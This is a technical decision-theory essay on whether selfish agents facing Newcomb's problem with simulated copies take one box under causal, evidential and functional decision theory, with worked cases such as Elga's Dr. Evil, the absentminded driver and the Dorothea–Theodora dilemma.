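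These thresholds are low only because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. Someone who cared about a copy at all would probably care enough to meet them, which makes the objection look easy to evade. But suppose the transparent box holds $900,000. With a perfect predictor, evidential decision theory still recommends one box, since $1,000,000 is more than $900,000. At *s* = ½, though, a causal agent now takes one box only if *w* is above 0.9. Someone who values a copy's dollar at 50 cents would take one box in the usual version and both boxes in this one. So a defender of CDT who wants it to recommend one box whenever EDT does has to assume that people value a copy's money almost as much as their own.

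The thresholds also assume that utility is proportional to money, although an extra $1,000 usually matters less to someone who has just received a million. Suppose the agent starts with $50,000, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and *w* is the weight it gives to another instance's utility. With the usual boxes and *s* = ½, it takes one box only if *w* is above about 0.0065 when it is sure the other instance will take both boxes, but only above about 0.0003 when it is sure the other will take one. If *w* is between these figures, both policies are ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow either one has no reason to switch. A fully selfish agent still takes both boxes, because it prefers an extra $1,000 however rich it is.

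### What if the simulated agent gets something?

So far the simulated agent has received nothing, but Aaronson allowed that it might get the same reward as the real agent, or the opposite one. To compare such cases, let *d* be how much better off the simulated agent itself is if it takes one box rather than two. A selfish agent then takes one box when

*sd* > (1 − *s*)K,

and an agent who also gives weight *w* to the real agent's winnings takes one box when *s*(*d* + *w*M) > (1 − *s*)K. In Carlsmith's version *d* is zero.

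Suppose first that the simulation runs long enough for the simulated agent to enjoy whatever it took, and that simulated money is as good to it as real money is to the real agent. Giving the simulated agent this stake weakens the case for taking one box. The contents of the simulated opaque box were fixed before the agent chose, so taking both boxes gets it an extra $1,000, and *d* is −K. A selfish agent now gains $1,000 by taking both boxes whichever instance it is. An agent with some concern for the other instance takes one box only if *sw*M > K, so *w* must be above K/(*s*M). At *s* = ½ that is 0.002, twice as much concern as before.

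The predictor may fill the simulated opaque box by the same method as the real one, using a second simulation run inside the first or before it. The first simulated agent may then find a million dollars that it can enjoy. The second simulated agent's choice determines what is in the first one's box, and the first one's choice determines what is in the real agent's. No instance's choice affects its own box, so a selfish agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more by doing so, however many simulations are added to the chain. With two simulations *s* is ⅔, so the concern needed for one-boxing is 0.0015, and it falls towards 0.001 as the chain gets longer.

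The outcome is different if the predictor waits until the simulated agent has chosen before settling what the simulated box contains. A commenter under *Dude, it's like you read my mind* pointed out that nothing in a simulated world can be physically committed in advance, since whoever runs it can always wait for your choice before deciding what the boxes contain. Aaronson replied that the simulated boxes must obey the same laws as real ones as far as the simulated agent is concerned. If the predictor does wait, and gives the simulated agent a million for taking one box and only the thousand for taking both, then taking one box leaves the simulated agent $999,000 richer than taking both. At *s* = ½, a selfish agent expects to get $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both.

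| What the simulated agent receives | *d* | Selfish agent's expected gain from taking one box, at *s* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | −$500 |
| The contents of simulated boxes filled beforehand | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| A million for one box, a thousand for two | $999,000 | $499,000 |
| The same amount as the real agent | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |
| A loss equal to the real agent's gain | −$1,000,000 | −$500,500 |

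In the fourth row, the selfish agent gains exactly as much from taking one box as the agent who cared about the real agent's money. It still cares only about itself, but the predictor has tied its reward to the real agent's. This link is an extra assumption about the experiment that an accurate simulation doesn't require.

Instead of offering a million, the predictor could let the simulated agent live on pleasantly if it takes one box and shut it down if it takes both. At *s* = ½, a selfish agent takes one box if it values the extra life at more than $1,000. In Carlsmith's version, the simulation ends after either choice, so an agent that wants to stay alive may have a selfish reason to delay choosing, but it has no selfish reason to take one box rather than both.

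### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The bribe in the last example works like the threat in Elga's Dr. Evil puzzle, which Aaronson had trouble reconciling with his own argument. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying it has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup is having exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering in the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

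Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he can't rule out that he is Dup and his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Elga imagines him protesting beforehand, "I don't care what happens to any duplicates", and being sure that he would still know who he was after reading the message. Elga thinks only that certainty is mistaken. Dr. Evil doesn't need to care about duplicates to have a reason to surrender, since he does it for his own sake, in case he is the one the Force would torture.

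Dr. Evil's condition for surrendering is the selfish agent's condition for taking one box, with different stakes. Elga gives no numbers, but suppose that torture is worse than good treatment by T for whoever undergoes it, and that the real Dr. Evil loses E by giving up the attack. If *s* is his probability of being Dup, a selfish Dr. Evil surrenders when *s*T > (1 − *s*)E. At *s* = ½ he surrenders if he would rather give up his plans than be tortured. T corresponds to *d*, the simulated agent's own gain from taking one box. In Carlsmith's case *d* is zero, so the agent prefers two boxes unless it is certain that it is the simulation, in which case it is indifferent.

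Uncertainty about who it is therefore gives a selfish causal agent a reason to act differently only if the act may affect the instance that performs it. Carlsmith's simulated agent controls a million dollars but doesn't care where it goes, so the uncertainty gives it no such reason. But Dup does have one, because he can save himself from torture by surrendering.

The copy's own choice has to affect what it has at stake. Aaronson changed Elga's story slightly when he retold it in a lecture, so that the real Dr. Evil's attack would kill the duplicate. A commenter noticed the change and reasoned that a selfish Dr. Evil should now attack. If he is the duplicate, pressing his own button does him no harm, and holding back wouldn't stop the real Dr. Evil. If he is real, he doesn't mind killing the duplicate.

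Aaronson thanked the commenter for the correction but still thought that Dr. Evil should hold back. The two are perfect clones and must make the same choice, so if Dr. Evil presses the button and turns out to be the duplicate, the real one will have pressed it too. This is close to what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*, in which an agent assumes that others in its position will choose as it does and picks whatever works out best if they all do. It isn't causal reasoning, because the duplicate doesn't cause the real Dr. Evil to press his button by pressing his own. A selfish causal agent attacks in Aaronson's version for the same reason that it takes both boxes in Carlsmith's, and surrenders only in Elga's.

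### How much depends on a credence of one half?

The Dr. Evil paper mainly defends a principle about belief that Elga calls INDIFFERENCE. Under this principle, you should give equal credence to two positions you might occupy if they are in the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside. Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil. The same principle would give an agent in front of the boxes *s* = ½ if the predictor always runs one simulation.

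In Elga's argument, researchers duplicate a man named Al overnight. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and doesn't affect the duplication. When Al wakes up, he may be Al or the duplicate, and the coin may have landed heads or tails. This gives four possibilities: HA (heads and Al), HD (heads and the duplicate), TA (tails and Al) and TD (tails and the duplicate). Elga makes three claims about Al's credences.

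1. His credence in heads should be 10%, since he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. It should also be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, since the coin is irrelevant to who he is.
3. It should still be 10% on the supposition that either HA or TD is true.

Elga supports the third claim, which is the controversial one, with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Someone was going to wake up in this state of mind either way, so whoever wakes up should still assign heads a probability of 10%. Together, the second and third claims imply that P(HA)/[P(HA) + P(TA)] equals P(HA)/[P(HA) + P(TD)]. P(TA) must then equal P(TD), so Al should consider it equally likely, if the coin landed tails, that he is Al or the duplicate. Adding the first claim gives the same result for heads.

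Weatherson's *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* argues that INDIFFERENCE treats uncertainty as if it were risk, and that principles of this kind tend to become incoherent in some paradoxical cases. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo's *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) argues that Elga's reasoning is circular, because the step about who wakes up is justified only if we already accept INDIFFERENCE.

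The dispute matters a great deal for Dr. Evil, who might reasonably carry on if he could reasonably be almost certain that he is the real one. It matters less for the simulation argument for one-boxing, because an agent who cares fully about the real agent's money needs *s* to be only just above 1/1001. It doesn't matter for Carlsmith's selfish agent, which takes both boxes at every value of *s* below 1 and so doesn't need a precise credence.

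Elga was uneasy about one consequence of the principle. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each due to be tortured if it surrenders. On reading the message, he would think he was probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of duplicates of him, Dr. Evil could respond with millions of brains, and the fate of the Earth would depend on what Elga calls a "brain race".

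A predictor could get a selfish agent to take one box in a similar way. Suppose it runs *N* simulations and each simulated agent gains *d* by taking one box. If the agent is equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1 instances, it takes one box when *Nd* is greater than *K*. For example, 1,001 simulated agents who each gain $1 are enough. If the simulated agents gain nothing, the selfish agent still takes both boxes, even if there are a million simulations.

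### When the agent's choice creates the copies

The forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a game in which every copy is paid for its own choice. A player can press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", a computer creates a thousand copies of her. Each copy faces what looks like the same choice, but its buttons create no further copies. The original gets $10 for "sim" and $9 for "not sim", and each copy gets $2 for "sim" and $1 for "not sim". The original and the copies each care only about the money they themselves receive.

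A selfish causal agent presses "sim", because doing so gets it a dollar more whichever instance it is. Several commenters found this troubling, because a player who presses "sim" should expect to be one of the copies and get about $2, while one who presses "not sim" can be sure that she is the original and has $9. But pressing "sim" only makes the original less sure that she isn't a copy. It doesn't turn her into one, and a causal agent doesn't give up a dollar to avoid being less sure.

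Some commenters thought the game would be more interesting with the copies' payments reversed, so that each copy gets $1 for "sim" and $2 for "not sim". Pressing "sim" now gains a selfish causal agent a dollar if it is the original and loses it a dollar if it is a copy, so it should press "sim" if *s* is below ½ and "not sim" if *s* is above. But *s* depends on what the agent expects to do. If it expects to press "sim", it is almost certainly a copy and wants to press "not sim", while if it expects to press "not sim", it must be the original, since there are no copies, and wants to press "sim".

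The only ratifiable policy is to randomise so that *s*, the agent's probability of being a copy, is exactly ½. If the agent presses "sim" with probability *p*, a thirder's *s* is 1000*p*/(1 + 1000*p*), which is ½ when *p* is one in a thousand. A halfer's is 1000*p*/1001, which is ½ when *p* is 0.5005. So a halfer presses "sim" about half the time and a thirder hardly ever does. Selfish agents' views on Sleeping Beauty therefore affect how they play this game, even if they would all take both of Newcomb's boxes regardless of those views.

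## Do the proofs that favour one-boxing assume that all instances share one payoff?

The proofs do assume a shared payoff. Several theorems show that a causal agent with the right self-locating credences has no reason to later abandon the policy that looked best in advance. If the predictor simulates the agent, these theorems cover Newcomb's problem, where the best policy in advance is to take one box. Each theorem assigns one utility to each way the world can end, and assumes that every instance of the agent wants to maximize that utility. Carlsmith's selfish agent takes both boxes unless it is certain that it is simulated. This does not contradict the theorems, because a selfish real agent and a selfish simulated agent have no such utility in common.

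### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) proved the first of these theorems in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, while working on a puzzle about memory. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He is absentminded, so when he comes to an exit he won't know which one it is.

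His plan must therefore be the same for both exits. Always turning off gets him 0 and never turning off gets him 1, so if he can't randomise, he should plan never to turn off. But when he reaches an exit with that plan in mind, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off is worth 2 on average. He now wants to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

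He can do better by randomising. If he drives on with probability *x* at each exit, he gets 4 with probability *x*(1 − *x*) and 1 with probability *x*², so his average payoff is 4*x* − 3*x*². This is highest when *x* is ⅔, where it equals 4/3. But he may still want to change this plan when he comes to an exit.

He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so in the long run three-fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits. Piccione and Rubinstein call credences that match these frequencies *consistent*. With these credences, turning off is worth ⅖ × 4 = 1.6. If he drives on and expects to follow his plan at any later exit, his expected payoff is 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so driving on is worth ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to abandon the plan.

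The credences matter here, because a halfer would think there was a ⅔ chance that this was the first exit. He would then value turning off at 1.33 and driving on at 1.67, so he would abandon the best plan. It also matters that the driver treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he kept the consistent credences but assumed that any new plan would apply at both exits, he would want to turn off with probability ⅔ instead of ⅓. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions about the other exit intuitive but think neither is always valid. A causal decision theorist has a reason to prefer the first, since the driver's choice at one exit doesn't cause him to choose the same way at the other. Briggs (2009) argues more generally in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

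### Why the best policy is ratifiable

*Generalised thirding* extends the driver's consistent credences to any problem in which an agent may face the same choice more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart. The agent's credence that it is at a particular decision point is

P(point) = (expected number of times it is at that point) / (expected number of decisions it makes),

where both expectations assume that the agent follows its policy. If the predictor simulates only on tails, each of the three possible points occurs half a time per game on average and the agent makes 1.5 decisions, so each point gets the thirder's credence of ⅓.

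A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest causal expected utility, given that the agent follows the policy everywhere else. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out in 2022 exactly which policies are ratifiable for a causal thirder, and Cooper and colleagues restate their result. Let V(*x*) be the expected utility, judged in advance, of taking one box with probability *x* at every decision point. A policy is ratifiable if and only if the slope V′(*x*) is zero when the agent randomises, zero or positive when it always takes one box, and zero or negative when it always takes both.

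To see why, suppose the agent raises *x* by a tiny amount *ε*. At each decision point, there is now an extra chance *ε* that it takes one box where it would have taken two. The chance that this happens at two points in the same game is about *ε*², which is small enough to ignore. The change in V is therefore the sum of the effects of switching at one point at a time while leaving the others alone. A causal agent calculates the same thing when it asks what would happen if it switched here and nowhere else. Points that occur more often count for more in V, and generalised thirding gives them correspondingly more credence. So

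V′(*x*) = (expected number of decisions) × (causal gain from taking one box rather than two).

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe this as a causal deviation that captures the dominant effect of making a small change at every decision point at once.

The formula gives the same figures as the earlier calculations. If the predictor always runs one simulation, V(*x*) is *x*M + (1 − *x*)K, so the slope is $999,000. The causal agent's gain is this slope divided by two decisions, or $499,500, which is why the evidential agent's advantage from one-boxing was exactly twice as large. If the predictor simulates only on tails, V(*x*) is (¼ + *x*/2)M + (1 − *x*)K, and the slope of $499,000 divided by 1.5 decisions gives the thirder's $332,667.

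At the best policy, no small change can raise V, so the best policy is always ratifiable. But a ratifiable policy may not be the best, because ratifiability depends only on the slope of V at that policy. The policy may be only a local maximum, or even a minimum. Suppose the driver gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second, and 2 for driving past both. If his policy is always to turn off, he knows he must be at the first exit, and he expects that if he drove on he would turn off at the second and get nothing. Always turning off is therefore ratifiable, although never turning off would get him twice as much.

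*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) gives a similar proof for a class of problems that includes Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, provided the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In these problems the agent remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on what it observes now. "SIA" is the self-indication assumption, another name for generalised thirding, and "UDT" is updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would judge best in advance. Taylor compares ratifiable but suboptimal policies to bad equilibria in cooperative games, where everyone would prefer a different outcome but nobody can reach it by changing only their own choice.

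### Where the shared payoff enters

Piccione and Rubinstein's utility function assigns a number to each complete history of the problem. To prove their theorem, they treat the driver at each exit as a separate "self" who can't control what the others do. These selves have different information, but they all have "the same payoff as the decision maker". This is a natural assumption about the driver, since the man at the first exit is the man who will later get home or sleep in a motel. It is also natural for another case they mention, an organisation whose agents act in different places but have the same interests.

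Later versions also assume a shared payoff. Taylor's utility function assigns a value to each terminal state, where the problem is over. Cooper and colleagues also assign utility to terminal states, and their agent obtains it when the problem ends. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that it can be useful to treat many running copies of one program as a single agent, including copies run in a simulation to test whether the program is trustworthy. A shared payoff makes sense there if the designer has given every copy the same goal, but it makes less sense for a copy of a person who wants money for herself.

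The proof assumes that all instances share one payoff when it equates the slope of V with the causal agent's gain. V measures how each instance's choice affects the utility of the final outcome. A causal agent considers, for each instance it might be, how its choice would affect what it would care about as that instance. These effects are the same only if every instance cares about the same final utility.

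The utility *u*(*h*, *i*) from the first section does not impose this requirement, because it depends on the instance *i* as well as the history *h*. If the predictor always runs one simulation, taking one box rather than two has the following effects.

| Who takes one box rather than two | Gain to the simulated agent | Gain to the real agent |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated agent | $0 | $1,000,000 |
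| The real agent | $0 | −$1,000 |

The slope of V is the sum of the last column, $999,000. An agent who cares about the real agent's money counts both entries in that column, whether it is the simulated agent or the real one. A selfish causal agent counts only the effect of each instance's choice on its own payoff, which is $0 for the simulated agent and −$1,000 for the real one. With a credence of ½ in being each instance, it again expects to lose $500 by taking one box.

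This loss is the same for every *x*, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. But one-boxing is still the best policy in advance, because someone who expects to be the real agent gets $1,000,000 from it and only $1,000 from taking both. Someone who thought they were equally likely to be either instance would halve both figures and still prefer one-boxing. So with separate payoffs, the best policy in advance may not be ratifiable.

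In ordinary games too, if all the players share one payoff, the best combination of choices is always an equilibrium, because any departure that helped one player would help them all, and no combination is better. If the players have separate payoffs, one of them may gain by departing from the combination that is best for the group. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and prove that equilibria of their modified kinds always exist. But an equilibrium need not be good for the players, and always taking both boxes is an equilibrium between selfish instances.

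### Can a shared utility represent selfishness?

One might try to fit a selfish agent into the theorem by adding a lottery at the start that decides which instance is "me". The utility of the final outcome is the money that instance receives. Each final outcome then has a single utility, so the theorem applies and one-boxing is ratifiable.

The agent choosing may be real or simulated, and the lottery may have picked either agent as "me", which gives four equally likely situations. If the lottery picked the real agent, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 when the simulated agent does it and loses $1,000 when the real agent does it. If the lottery picked the simulated agent, the choice doesn't affect the utility. One-boxing therefore gains $249,750 on average, but all of the advantage comes from the case where the simulated agent is choosing and the lottery picked the real agent. In that case the simulated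 agent is still choosing so that someone else gets the money, so the lottery has brought back the concern for others that selfishness was supposed to exclude.

In some problems, however, selfish instances make the same choices as instances with a shared payoff. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) shows that a causal thirder always maximises her expected payout in *additive* games, whereas a halfer sometimes doesn't. Roughly, these are games in which each choice earns its own amount and the player receives the total. In Neal's bets with Sleeping Beauty, for example, accepting a bet on Monday affects what Beauty wins on Monday but not on Tuesday.

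If each waking Beauty cares only about the bet she is making now, then as a thirder she accepts it, just as she would if she cared about her total winnings. Her selfishness makes no difference because her choice at one waking doesn't affect her winnings at another. In the table above, by contrast, the real agent gains the million from the simulated agent's choice. So we can't infer what selfish agents should do in Newcomb's problem from results about bets on individual wakings, even though the credences are the same.

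### Dorothea and Theodora

The assumption is harder to notice when the story describes the agent as selfish. Cooper and colleagues adapt the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners would serve less time by testifying against the other, but both would serve less if neither testified than if both did. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, because a sleeping drug stops her from remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Each twin is self-interested and wants to keep her own sentence short.

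If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets a utility of 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise she gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperating therefore always costs Dorothea 2, while Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her. Dorothea may randomise, and she thinks that if she cooperates with probability *x*, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(*x*) = 1/6 + 2*x*² − (4/3)*x*³.

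In this version of the story, Theodora is less decisive than Dorothea. F is 5/6 if Dorothea is certain to cooperate and 1/6 if she is certain to defect.

Dorothea can get exactly the same probabilities by imagining that her sister Theodora simulates her, though Theodora doesn't literally do so. At each of the two awakenings, the imagined Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 she does what the majority of them do, and otherwise she does the opposite. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 1/7 that she is the real one and 6/7 that she is a simulation.

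If Dorothea is simulated, her choice matters only if the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has a probability of 2*x*(1 − *x*). In that case, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(*x*), and the benefit is then 3. Multiplying these together, cooperating is worth 4F(*x*)*x*(1 − *x*) if she is simulated. If she is the real Dorothea, it costs her 2. Her expected gain is therefore

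(6/7) × 4F(*x*)*x*(1 − *x*) − (1/7) × 2.

This is zero when *x* is about 0.36 or 0.88. At 0.88, cooperating is worth about 0.33 to a simulated Dorothea, and the 6/7 chance of gaining that much balances the 1/7 chance of losing 2. If all the other simulations make the same choice, one simulation can't change the majority, so always defecting is also ratifiable and always cooperating isn't.

The expected utility in advance is V(*x*) = 2(1 − *x*) + 3F(*x*)², and its slope is seven times the expected gain above, as the general formula requires. The next table compares the four policies. In the last column, Dorothea cares only about her own instance, and nothing good or bad happens to the simulations.

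| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility in advance | Ratifiable if she cares about the real Dorothea's sentence | Ratifiable if she cares only about her own instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes | No |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 2.08 | No | No |

The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time. Cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst policy, but a causal thirder who expects to follow it sees no gain in changing. So even with a shared payoff, the theorem doesn't imply that a causal agent will reach the best policy.

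In this calculation, Dorothea's self-interest is concern for herself as a person, not just for the instance making the choice. She counts the real Dorothea's sentence in full, even though she thinks there is a 6/7 chance that she is a simulation who will never go to prison. If she cared only about her own instance, she would gain nothing by cooperating if simulated and lose 2 if real. Her expected gain from cooperating would be −2/7 at every value of *x*, so she would always defect.

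A little concern for the real Dorothea would not change this. Let *w* again be the weight a simulated Dorothea gives to the real one's utility. A policy that includes cooperation is ratifiable only if *w* is at least about 0.57, because a single simulation rarely changes what Theodora does at both awakenings. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a weight of 0.001 was enough.

The number of imagined simulations is partly arbitrary. Theodora could run a fourth simulation at each awakening and ignore it without changing the behaviour the model predicts. Dorothea's credence that she is herself would fall to 1/9, but Cooper and colleagues prove that the ratifiable policies would stay the same. The instance-selfish Dorothea would still defect, since her expected gain from cooperating would be −2/9.

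In a second version of the story, Theodora's behaviour follows a formula that no finite number of simulations can reproduce. Cooper and colleagues apply a more general rule, which gives Dorothea a credence of 5/6 that she is Theodora at one of her awakenings. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises by 0.2 the chance that Theodora cooperates both times. They value this increase at 3 × 0.2, using Dorothea's payoffs, and get an expected gain from cooperating of 1/6. But a self-interested person who turned out to be Theodora would presumably care about Theodora's sentence. Cooperating both times lowers Theodora's payoff by 2, whatever Dorothea does, so using Theodora's payoffs changes the expected gain to −2/3. Dorothea's credences are the same in both calculations, and she cooperates only if she would want a shorter sentence for Dorothea even if she were Theodora.

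### Could different credences make a selfish agent take one box?

Cooper and colleagues try to reconcile CDT with the best policy by changing only the agent's self-locating beliefs. They require that these beliefs not depend on the agent's utility function, so an agent can't adopt different credences just because it is selfish.

Even when all instances share a payoff, their method requires the behaviour of everything that depends on the agent to vary continuously with the agent's policy, and most of their results also require that behaviour to have a well-defined slope. They call a theory of self-locating belief *faithful* if, under it, the agent always has some credence of being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and treats its choice as making that copy more likely to choose the same way. They prove that if behaviour can jump as the policy changes, there are problems whose best policy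 isn't ratifiable on any faithful theory, unless the theory assigns credence to situations with no chance of occurring. They also show that they can't drop the assumption that instances randomise independently of one another.

A selfish agent faces the difficulty even when V has no sudden jumps. In the simulation version of Newcomb's problem, V is a straight line, and generalised thirding works perfectly if all instances share the payoff. But a faithful theory must give the agent some credence that it is the real one, and any such credence makes a selfish agent take both boxes. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable for a selfish agent on any faithful theory.

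## Do evidential and functional decision theory need concern for copies?

When the boxes are opaque, neither theory needs concern for copies to recommend one-boxing. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and cares only about its own instance takes one box because, if it is the real agent, doing so is strong evidence that the box contains $1 million. Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends one-boxing, for a different reason. If the agent can see into both boxes, concern for copies can matter under EDT. In some versions, a selfish EDT agent leaves with $1,000, while one who cares about the real agent leaves with $1 million.

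### The selfish agent's sums under EDT

Suppose the predictor always runs one perfect simulation, so *s* is ½. If the agent is simulated, it gets nothing. If it is real and takes one box, the simulated agent did the same, and the real agent gets $1,000,000. If it is real and takes both, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. On average, taking one box yields $500,000 and taking both yields $500.

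For a fallible predictor, let *q* be the probability that the prediction is right, given that the agent is the real one. Then

V(one box) = (1 − *s*)*q*M

V(two boxes) = (1 − *s*)[(1 − *q*)M + K].

Both lines contain the factor 1 − *s*, so it doesn't affect the choice unless *s* is 1. One-boxing is better when *q* is above ½(1 + K/M), or 0.5005, the same threshold Lewis found for someone who knows they are real. With 99% accuracy and *s* = ½, one-boxing is worth $495,000 and two-boxing $5,500. If the predictor runs 999 perfect simulations, the values fall to $1,000 and $1, but one-boxing is still better.

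This cancellation requires *s* to be the same whichever option the agent takes, which means the choice must not be evidence about which instance the agent is. That condition holds here because both instances start in the same state and see the same room, so they are equally likely to take one box.

With a perfect predictor and *s* = ½, the selfish evidential agent prefers one box by $499,500, the same margin as a causal agent who wants the real agent to have the money. The causal agent counts the million when it is simulated, because it can then cause the predictor to fill the box, while the selfish evidential agent counts it when it is real, because it can then spend it. The margins are equal because the two cases are equally likely and both agents lose $1,000 by taking one box if they are real.

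The match also holds for the predictor that simulates only on tails. A selfish evidential agent prefers one box by $332,667 if it is a thirder and by $249,250 if it is a halfer, the same margins as for the unselfish causal agent. The halfer's margin is smaller because *q* is the accuracy the agent expects if it is real. Over many games the predictor is right 75% of the time, but a halfer who supposes itself real thinks the coin probably landed heads, and so puts the accuracy at only two-thirds.

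Concern for copies can be added to the sum for a perfect predictor. If a simulated agent gives weight *w* to the real agent's money, the advantage of one box is

(1 − *s* + *sw*)(M − K).

This is positive at *w* = 0, and concern makes it larger. At *s* = ½, even an agent spiteful enough to pay 90 cents to stop another instance from getting a dollar takes one box. If the transparent box holds $900,000, a causal agent takes one box only when *w* is above 0.9, but a selfish evidential agent still prefers one box by $50,000.

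### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain FDT with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each *subjunctively depends* on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a calculator in Paris had shown a different number, a scribe copying its display would have written a different number. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

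The three theories compare options by varying different things. Let V be the agent's payoff, *a* an option and *x* what the agent has observed.

| Theory | Choose the *a* that maximises the expected value of V |
|---|---|
| EDT | given that I do *a* and have observed *x* |
| CDT | if an intervention set my act to *a*, given that I have observed *x* |
| FDT | if an intervention set the output of my decision procedure on input *x* to *a* |

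CDT's intervention changes only what the act causes, while FDT's changes everything that depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, including what a copy does in another room. The simulated agent and the real agent run the same procedure on the same observations, so an FDT agent who imagines the output being "one box" imagines both of them taking one box. A selfish agent with a ½ chance of being real then gets $500,000 on average from one-boxing and $500 from two-boxing, as under EDT.

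This calculation extends the published theory a little. Yudkowsky and Soares assign utilities to outcomes, whereas a selfish agent's utility also depends on which instance the agent is. But they do apply FDT to self-interested agents. In their prisoner's dilemma example, an agent facing her psychological twin cooperates because she would be "personally better off" if both did. They also describe the agent in Newcomb's problem as having a twin in the predictor's mind, though their calculation for that problem omits the possibility that she is the twin.

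*Cheating Death in Damascus* treats an agent as one instantiation of a decision algorithm. On this view, if you control what the algorithm outputs, you also control what every other instantiation of it does. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that cooperation with a copy requires only that the copy share your decision algorithm, which is much smaller than your entire mind, so the copy can differ from you in other ways, such as its taste in whiteboard drawings.

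EDT and FDT can disagree when a choice is correlated with something that doesn't run the agent's decision procedure. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The standard form of EDT advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. FDT advises an agent who enjoys smoking to smoke, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision. Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", using Newcomb's problem as his example. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree that EDT has this flaw but deny that Newcomb's problem demonstrates it, since FDT and other rivals of EDT give the same verdict there.

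FDT faces a different difficulty because it requires an agent to consider what would follow if a deterministic procedure gave an output other than the one it does give, which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of such reasoning. It seems clear enough that a perfect copy's behaviour depends on the same function as the original's, but it is less clear how similar an imperfect copy must be for this to hold.

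### A simulated agent that knows it is simulated

Now suppose that a sign on the wall of the simulated room says that the room is simulated. The agent's *s* is 1, and both options are worth nothing to it under EDT, so it can choose either. Its choice still determines whether the real agent finds a million dollars, but a selfish agent has no reason to care about that.

Uncertainty about identity therefore matters here too, even though *s* cancels out of the comparison. In the simulation argument for CDT, it gave the agent a chance of causing the million to be there. Here it gives the simulated agent a chance of being the one who gets the million, and so a selfish reason to take one box. Without this uncertainty, the real agent is also worse off. If the simulated agent read the sign and tossed a coin, the real agent's choice would no longer be evidence of the simulated agent's choice, and a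 real agent who knew this would take both boxes.

FDT agrees if the agent counts only what it can receive given that it is simulated. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, as in updateless decision theory, an observation changes which input the agent considers but not its probabilities. If the agent keeps the ½ probability of being real that it had before reading the sign, it will still take one box.

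### Seeing a full box

Suppose instead that both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates you looking at a full box. If the simulated you takes only that box, the predictor puts the million in the real one. Otherwise, it leaves the real one empty. You then look at the real box and see the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss transparent boxes without raising the possibility that the agent is simulated. In this case EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes, since the agent can see the million and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. FDT still recommends one box. With a 99% accurate predictor, a procedure that outputs "one box" on seeing a full box earns about $990,010 on average, while one that outputs "both" earns about $11,000 because it rarely sees a full box.

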